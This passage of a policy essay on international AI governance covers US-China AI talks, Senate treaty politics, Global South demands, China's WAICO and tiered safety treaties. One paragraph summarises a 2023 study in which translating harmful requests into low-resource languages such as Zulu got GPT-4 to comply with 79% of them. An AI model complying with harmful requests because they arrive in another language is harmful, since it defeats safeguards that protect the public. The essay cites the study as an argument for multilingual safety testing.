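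At that meeting UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems, shared methods of verifying risks, and "credible and independent oversight", as reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His request would be a good test of China's position because it goes well beyond the UN's Global Dialogue, which China welcomed in Ma's *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025) and which cannot impose obligations. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as "not opposed" to international oversight within a UN framework, which seems about right but falls well short of saying that China would consent to it.

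### What the two have agreed with each other

Most of what is public about the agreements between the United States and China comes from officials describing them:

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May | A planned protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a television interview |
| September | A bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | A US announcement after the two presidents met |
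| November | Some "joint guardrails" are needed | President Trump, who gave no details |
| November | AI should stay "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| November | Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent; no written statement released after the talks mentions it |

GCSP describes the May interview, and Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports the September announcement. The November talks took place in Shenzhen. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) gives Trump's and China's versions, and Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) gives Bessent's.

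The incident channel is the most practical item. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call could stop Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack. But a government could still stay silent unless it had also accepted a duty to report. The channel also would not have helped Australia, which is not a party to it.

The November statements are harder to use. China's phrase covers all AI but could mean almost anything. Bessent's version is narrower and would matter a good deal if China confirmed it. A better precedent is the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and President Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their published accounts, but even that was a statement of principle with no inspection.

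### The Senate vote of 1997

Even if a future president wanted a treaty, the US Constitution would require two-thirds of the senators present to approve it. The Senate has a record of opposing treaties that bind the United States but not its competitors.

On 25 July 1997, five months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It advised the president not to sign any climate agreement that

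1. required new emission limits from developed countries, unless it also required new limits from developing countries in the same period, or
2. would seriously harm the US economy.

The resolution had no legal force. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 anyway, but never asked the Senate to approve it. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, complaining that it exempted 80% of the world, including China and India.

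A tiered design for AI would also exempt most of the world, so this looks like a very bad sign. Other Senate votes suggest that unequal duties are not always fatal:

| Vote | Duties of the United States | Duties of other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1969: approved 83 to 15 | Negotiate on disarmament, with no deadline | Most give up the option of nuclear weapons and accept inspection |
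| Montreal Protocol, 1988: approved 83 to 0 | Halve its consumption of CFCs | The same cuts, with a ten-year delay for many developing countries |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, April 1997: approved 74 to 26 | Destroy its chemical weapons and open chemical plants to inspectors | The same |
| Byrd-Hagel resolution, July 1997: passed 95 to 0 | New emission limits, which the Senate opposed | No new limits for developing countries |

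In all three treaties that the Senate approved, the other countries also had real duties. But cost mattered too, since replacing CFCs was far cheaper than replacing coal and oil. We therefore can't tell from these votes how much of the opposition in 1997 was about fairness.

A tiered AI treaty has a big advantage over Kyoto because China would be in the upper tier, but only if the capability threshold is low enough to include China's developers. A duty on every state not to host unlicensed frontier training would also help, because a president could then truthfully say that no state was exempt.

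China has no comparable obstacle, since its legislature ratifies what the leadership has already decided. American negotiators therefore need to persuade only the leadership.

### Assurance about the rival

The best reason for either country to accept duties is that the other would accept them too. Suppose compulsory testing delays each new model by a month. Neither country falls behind the other if both require it, but if only one does, its developers lose a month on every model. Each government could therefore accept the delay if it could check that the other was enforcing it.

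This explains why Washington and Beijing are talking, but it gives neither a reason to answer to 191 other states. Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles for years without oversight from an assembly of states, and Washington and Beijing could do something similar.

With an international body, inspectors from third countries could do the work, so neither country would have to let its main competitor's engineers into its laboratories. If the inspectors reported to every state, a country caught cheating would also lose standing, and perhaps customers, in many countries besides its rival. Both are sensible reasons for an international body, though neither government has publicly given them.

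### Access to markets

The United States and China already accept review by a nearly universal body when trade depends on it. Members of the World Trade Organization take turns having their trade policies reviewed, and any member may ask questions. Both countries have undergone these reviews for about two decades, presumably because they value membership far more than they mind the embarrassment.

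The threat of losing trade also helped win American approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out, and the American chemical industry, which thought it might lose as much as $600 million a year in sales, lobbied for approval. Congress then allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and it would surely want the same exception in an AI treaty.

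For AI, no large group of buyers has made international review a condition of buying. Foreign customers clearly matter to Washington, since the July 2025 US executive order on AI exports aims to have the world adopt American technology, standards and governance models. But some buyers want fewer safeguards. Reuters reported that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools were more restricted.

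A big market can set conditions for AI companies directly. The EU's AI Act places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold there. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the accompanying code of practice in 2025, while Meta refused. This gives Europeans some protection without the US government accepting any duties. Kenya could not do the same, because few developers would change a model to keep Kenyan customers.

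### Legitimacy for rules that others must follow

The United States and China will need other governments' help to keep dangerous models away from terrorists or to stop developers from moving to countries with looser rules. Those governments may be more willing to help if both countries accept some checks themselves.

Nuclear inspections offer a precedent. In the 1960s, West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not require them in the United States. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear sites to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance. The offer required little of the United States and made it easier to win support for the treaty. A modern equivalent might let an international body see the safety tests of commercial AI models but not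 military ones.

The current US government seems fairly indifferent to the legitimacy that comes from review by all states. In November 2025 it skipped its turn in the UN Human Rights Council's regular review, one of the mildest forms of universal review, where any member state can make recommendations and the government concerned may reject them all. Gold (2026) observes in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" put him at odds even with Xi, and the isolation has not visibly troubled the White House.

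Legitimacy ought to matter more to China, which has founded its own AI organisation and presents itself as the champion of developing countries. It would be awkward for China to refuse to answer their questions about its models. It attended its human rights review in January 2024, though it rejected the recommendations it disliked. But in July 2021 it turned down a World Health Organization plan to study the origins of Covid-19 further, which included auditing laboratories in Wuhan. China would probably accept questions from an assembly well before it accepted inspectors who could check its answers.

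### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, but that alone will not produce a treaty. Only the president can negotiate one and submit it to the Senate, Trump's term runs until January 2029, and approval would need Republican votes.

Congress has more power over domestic law. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Congress could start from the bipartisan 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, which would use a compute threshold to define the most powerful systems, according to GCSP.

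A US law requiring AI developers to test their models could make a later treaty easier. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, so American companies had already cut some of their CFC use and wanted foreign competitors to face similar limits. With a testing law in place, the US government would lose less by promising other countries the same tests, and it would have a reason to want China bound too.

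The new majorities can also act without the president. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts hearings and subpoenas, which could bring out test results and incident reports that foreign governments have no power to demand. The Senate could also pass a resolution like the one of 1997, this time stating the terms on which it would welcome an AI treaty. The resolution would not be binding, but it would show Beijing whether an agreement had a chance of outlasting Trump.

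Even without a treaty, Congress could give other countries the incident warnings they want. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within about 72 hours. A federal law could require developers to give the same warning to any foreign government whose systems an American model had breached. Under such a law, Australia would have had a right to hear about the Medicare breach within days of its discovery, though a later Congress could take that right away.

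## How have governments and campaigners in the Global South responded?

Governments in the Global South have mostly asked for more influence over AI rules and better access to the technology, and have said little about tiered designs specifically. Their interest in AI is growing quickly. In September 2026, 128 delegations raised it at the UN, up from five in 2022 (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes eight governments from the Global South, none of them on a proposal to bind only capability holders. Kenya and South Africa came closest to a direct response by signing the Norwegian and Finnish call for control of frontier models, but the call leaves open which states would have duties.

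The eight governments want different things, and campaigners have added a demand of their own:

| Demand | Who made it | What a tiered design could offer |
|---|---|---|
| A say in the rules | Barbados, South Africa, DR Congo | A seat in the assembly, and stronger voting rights if capability holders agree |
| Technology and finance | Bangladesh, DR Congo, South Africa | A fund or shared computing power, though safety duties alone provide neither |
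| Freedom from restriction | Nigeria, India, Argentina and, in part, Pakistan | No duties below the threshold, except a promise not to host unlicensed frontier training |
| Strict duties on the leading states | Campaigners | Testing, supervision and incident reporting |

A tiered design is best at imposing strict duties on the leading states. None of the eight governments clearly asked for such duties in these speeches, so their support would depend heavily on what else the treaty contained.

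### A say in the rules

Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados told the General Assembly that AI will affect every state, so its rules should be ones that "every State has had the opportunity to shape". This is very close to the all-affected principle. It also fits a tiered design, since her argument concerns who shapes the rules, not who has to carry them out. But an opportunity to shape a rule could mean anything from a ten-minute speech to a vote, and capability holders would presumably prefer to give other states less influence.

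The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, was more specific. She told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had not adequately helped to create, Dunya News reported. Banking regulators outside the Basel Committee have been in roughly that position for decades. To meet Wagner's demand, an AI body would have to involve other states while it was still drafting standards.

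Türkiye, which is not usually counted in the Global South, wants a UN convention on AI. Every UN member could help negotiate one, and it could still place the main safety duties only on states with frontier developers.

### Do minerals give African states bargaining power?

South Africa and DR Congo connected AI to their minerals. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules and called for more minerals to be processed on the continent. Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, specifically mentioned cobalt, according to Jahangir and Hendrix.

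DR Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt and has shown that it can move the market. It suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, and prices rose sharply. But most cobalt goes into batteries and metal alloys, so a shortage would hurt carmakers long before it affected frontier AI developers. Chinese companies also own many of the Congolese mines and refine most of the world's cobalt.

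China's limits on rare earth exports helped it win concessions from the United States in 2025, so minerals can be useful in a negotiation. But China dominates both the mining and refining of rare earths, and its customers had few alternatives. African governments would have more leverage if they processed more of their minerals themselves, as Lamola wants, though building that industry would take years. For now, minerals are more likely to win them investment than a vote on how OpenAI tests its models.

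### Access as the price of consent

Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access to modern technologies. Suminwa supported a proposed fund to build countries' AI capacity. Neither government offered to accept a safety treaty in return, but a treaty's sponsors could propose that exchange.

Estimates of the value of access to AI vary widely. The World Bank has said AI could let developing countries achieve a century of development in a decade if they close gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts the possible gain for sub-Saharan Africa at about 4% of output over the next decade, under the right conditions. The IMF's figure seems safer for planning, and a gain of that size would still be well worth having. However, cheaper AI will do little for a clinic without electricity.

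The type of access matters too. Wagner told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users" of technology designed elsewhere, so cheap subscriptions to American or Chinese models would not satisfy DR Congo. The supplier can also easily cancel a subscription. An open-weight model is harder to take away, but a country needs chips and engineers to run and adapt it.

Most governments would gain more from spending AI funding on specialists than on chips. In February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a $3 billion global AI fund. Divided equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, it would provide about $22 million each. At $30,000 a chip, that would buy roughly 750 H100s, with nothing left for buildings or power, and those chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The same $22 million could employ 20 specialists at $100,000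 a year for about eleven years. They could help adapt existing models and judge what the capability holders reported.

A promise of access needs an amount and a payment schedule, or it could be as vague as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of nuclear technology. Capability holders will want something definite in return, such as a country's promise not to host unlicensed frontier training. The AI treaty could make payments depend on the country keeping that promise. They should not depend on how the country votes, since capability holders could then use the fund to buy the assembly's agreement.

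### Freedom to build and deploy AI

In a speech delivered for President Bola Tinubu, Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, refused to give up the country's technological future to "paranoia". He acknowledged that people could use AI in war but emphasised its use in health, education and farming. A duty on American developers to test their models would not stop Nigeria from using AI in these areas, though it might delay some models. If the IMF's 4% gain arrived evenly over ten years, delaying every model by a month would leave output only about 0.03% lower at a given date than it would have been without the delay. Nigeria would have more to fear from rules that stopped the release of open-weight models or made advanced chips harder to buy.

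India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, asserted that each nation has a right to develop its own models and decide how to deploy them. Most national and regional projects are too small to reach a threshold as high as 10²⁶ operations. Latam-GPT, an open model for Latin America led by the Chilean research centre CENIA, is far below it. India could reach the threshold much sooner. By the end of 2025 its government had arranged for developers to share over 38,000 AI chips. Working together, 32,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, though many of India's chips are less powerful than an H100 and they are spread across several companies.

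India's position is compatible with a tiered design if the treaty lets an Indian developer train a frontier model under the same tests as an American one, but not if Jaishankar meant that India alone should decide whether such a model is safe to release. The speech does not make clear whether he meant this, and India would probably keep both options open in a negotiation.

Argentina would be much harder to bring in. President Javier Milei promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively and offered limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents, as well as tax incentives, which are terms a haven might offer. In October 2025 OpenAI and Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a data centre in Argentina of up to 500 megawatts. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a 500-megawatt site could power more than 350,000 H100s, enough to perform more than 10²⁷ operations in 90 days.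 If a developer used it for training, Argentina would become a capability holder whose government opposed in principle the duties that status would bring.

### What campaigners and researchers want

On 3 July 2026, just before the UN's Global Dialogue opened, two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, published demands that come closer to differentiated duties. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of digital rights groups, summarises them in *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global* (2026). The coalitions object that a handful of American and Chinese companies control more than 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, while communities in the South supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water without much power or benefit.

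The coalitions want the Dialogue to apply common but differentiated responsibilities to international cooperation on AI. They also want it to

- end "AI extractivism", their term for this use of the South's labour and resources
- deal with corporate impunity in data and AI supply chains
- design a framework for data governance that produces global equity
- invest in public computing power for the whole world.

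A tiered safety treaty could slightly reduce corporate impunity, for example by requiring incident reports and making developers pay for damage. It would do almost nothing to raise the wages of people who label training data. The coalitions might therefore support heavier duties on the United States and China, but testing frontier models would meet only a small part of their demands. They could reasonably complain if governments adopted their principle without the economic demands behind it.

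Some researchers in the South have worked on frontier safety more directly. Cecil Abungu founded the ILINA Program, a research group in Nairobi. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), which Abungu wrote with colleagues, argues that the subject deserves these governments' attention despite their many other urgent problems. In late 2024 Singapore organised testers from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four language models, using English and local languages. Cultural bias is a different subject from losing control of an advanced system, but the testers practised skills that a review body would need.

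There is good evidence that English-language tests can miss dangerous failures. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach of Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with relatively little online text, such as Zulu. By trying several of these languages, they got OpenAI's GPT-4 to comply with 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. GPT-4 is now obsolete and developers have had years to fix the problem, but a government shouldn't assume that a model that is safe in English is also safe in Zulu. South African testers would bring language skills that a laboratory in California may lack.

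They could already contribute through a few public bodies. Kenya was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and India announced its own institute in January 2025.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's answer to the demand for access is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, according to SESEC, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported that the signatories were China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve other Asian countries. Iran, Vietnam, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Brunei, Georgia and Dominica also signed at the end of July, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. By November, China's foreign ministry counted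 38 founding members, Xinhua reported.

China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to ratify it. Russia's government published its acceptance on 18 November, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik.

The organisation aims to promote international cooperation and guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its first priority is to build members' capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation, Xinhua reported. It also plans to encourage shared open-source projects and support the UN's role in AI governance, including the Global Digital Compact.

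The founding agreement gives Tanzania the same formal vote as China in the Council, which is more than most published designs for safety bodies would give it. But the organisation imposes no frontier safety duties. In its report, Xinhua assures readers that joining will not unnecessarily constrain a country's AI development. That should appeal to governments that share Nigeria's view, and it also suits China's frontier developers.

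Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a response to the Global South's call. Guterres attended and said every nation needs a seat at the table. The number of signatories suggests that the offer is attractive, but it is weak evidence of their views on safety rules, since they did not have to accept any.

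Membership in WAICO does not seem to prevent countries from supporting stricter proposals. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in July and the Norwegian and Finnish call in September. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, also signed the agreement in Shanghai, and two months later told the Security Council that Pakistan took seriously calls to slow frontier AI.

WAICO could still make a tiered safety treaty harder to negotiate. A government that can get training and technology from China without accepting any duties has less reason to agree to the treaty to get them, and it can ask the treaty's sponsors for a better offer. The strength of this alternative depends largely on how much China spends, because a vote in the Council does not by itself provide chips.

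### Would tiers entrench the current leaders?

Dar warned the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". The worry is that a few countries or companies would use safety as a reason to control everyone else's access to AI. Applied to tiered designs, the argument runs:

1. To prevent havens, a tiered design needs every state to promise not to host unlicensed frontier training.
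2. Capability holders would have the most influence over the conditions for a licence.
3. They would gain from conditions that their own developers could meet and newcomers could not.
4. A tiered design would therefore let the current leaders decide who may compete with them.

Even if the leaders wrote no unfair conditions, equal rules could favour large companies. Suppose the required tests and audits cost $50 million per model. An American developer that spends $2 billion on a model would pay 2.5% extra, but an Indian newcomer that spends $200 million would pay 25%. The leaders also built their companies before these rules existed, which other countries can't do.

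In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced AI chips. It let 18 allies and partners buy the chips freely, limited sales to most other countries and blocked sales to China. No African or Latin American country was among the 18, and the countries facing limits had no vote on them. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. After that episode, a diplomat from Brazil or Nigeria has good reason to ask which countries would carry the burden when an American describes a tiered system.

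Unlike the chip rule, a tiered safety treaty would place its heaviest duties on the leaders. If it did only that, it would slow the United States and China slightly and leave everyone else alone, which is close to the opposite of entrenchment. The risk of entrenchment comes from the licences and chip restrictions that designers add to stop developers from moving elsewhere. The second premise is therefore the most important, because a treaty can limit the leaders' influence over licences.

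Any developer in a member state could have a right to a licence if it passes the published tests, and could appeal to independent experts if a government or inspector refuses. The licence conditions should concern the model and the developer's security, not how many frontier models the company has trained before. New conditions could require separate majorities of capability holders and other states. A fund could cover most of the $50 million for a first-time developer from a poorer country.

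None of this would give India the money or chips to catch up. The leaders would probably keep most of their advantage with or without a treaty, which could at most avoid adding to it. A cap on training compute would be harder to defend, because whoever is ahead when it takes effect might stay ahead for as long as it lasts.

### The case for tiers from the South

The best reason for a country such as Kenya to support a tiered treaty is that it has few other ways to protect itself:

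1. Frontier AI could seriously harm people in the Global South, whose governments have less capacity to limit the damage.
2. Most of these governments can't make foreign developers test their models or report incidents.
3. The governments that host the developers can.
4. A treaty that binds those governments would therefore protect the South in a way that its own laws cannot.

Even Australia, a rich country and a close American ally, waited 84 days to hear about the Medicare breach. A health ministry in Malawi might wait longer, and would be less likely to discover a breach itself. A treaty duty to warn every affected government within a few days would give Malawi protection it could not secure alone.

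Tiers would also leave Malawi's few experts more time to work on fraud, privacy or AI in schools than if every member had the same duties. An agreement between only the United States and China would spare them that work too, but it would give Malawi no say in the rules.

This case holds even if Nigerians think a catastrophe is unlikely. If American and Chinese developers pay for the tests, even a modest risk makes the tests worthwhile for Nigerians, provided that testing does not keep useful models from them. But the case depends on the duties being specific, because a government that gave up the chance to host frontier training in return for a promise to "cooperate on safety" would have made a poor bargain.
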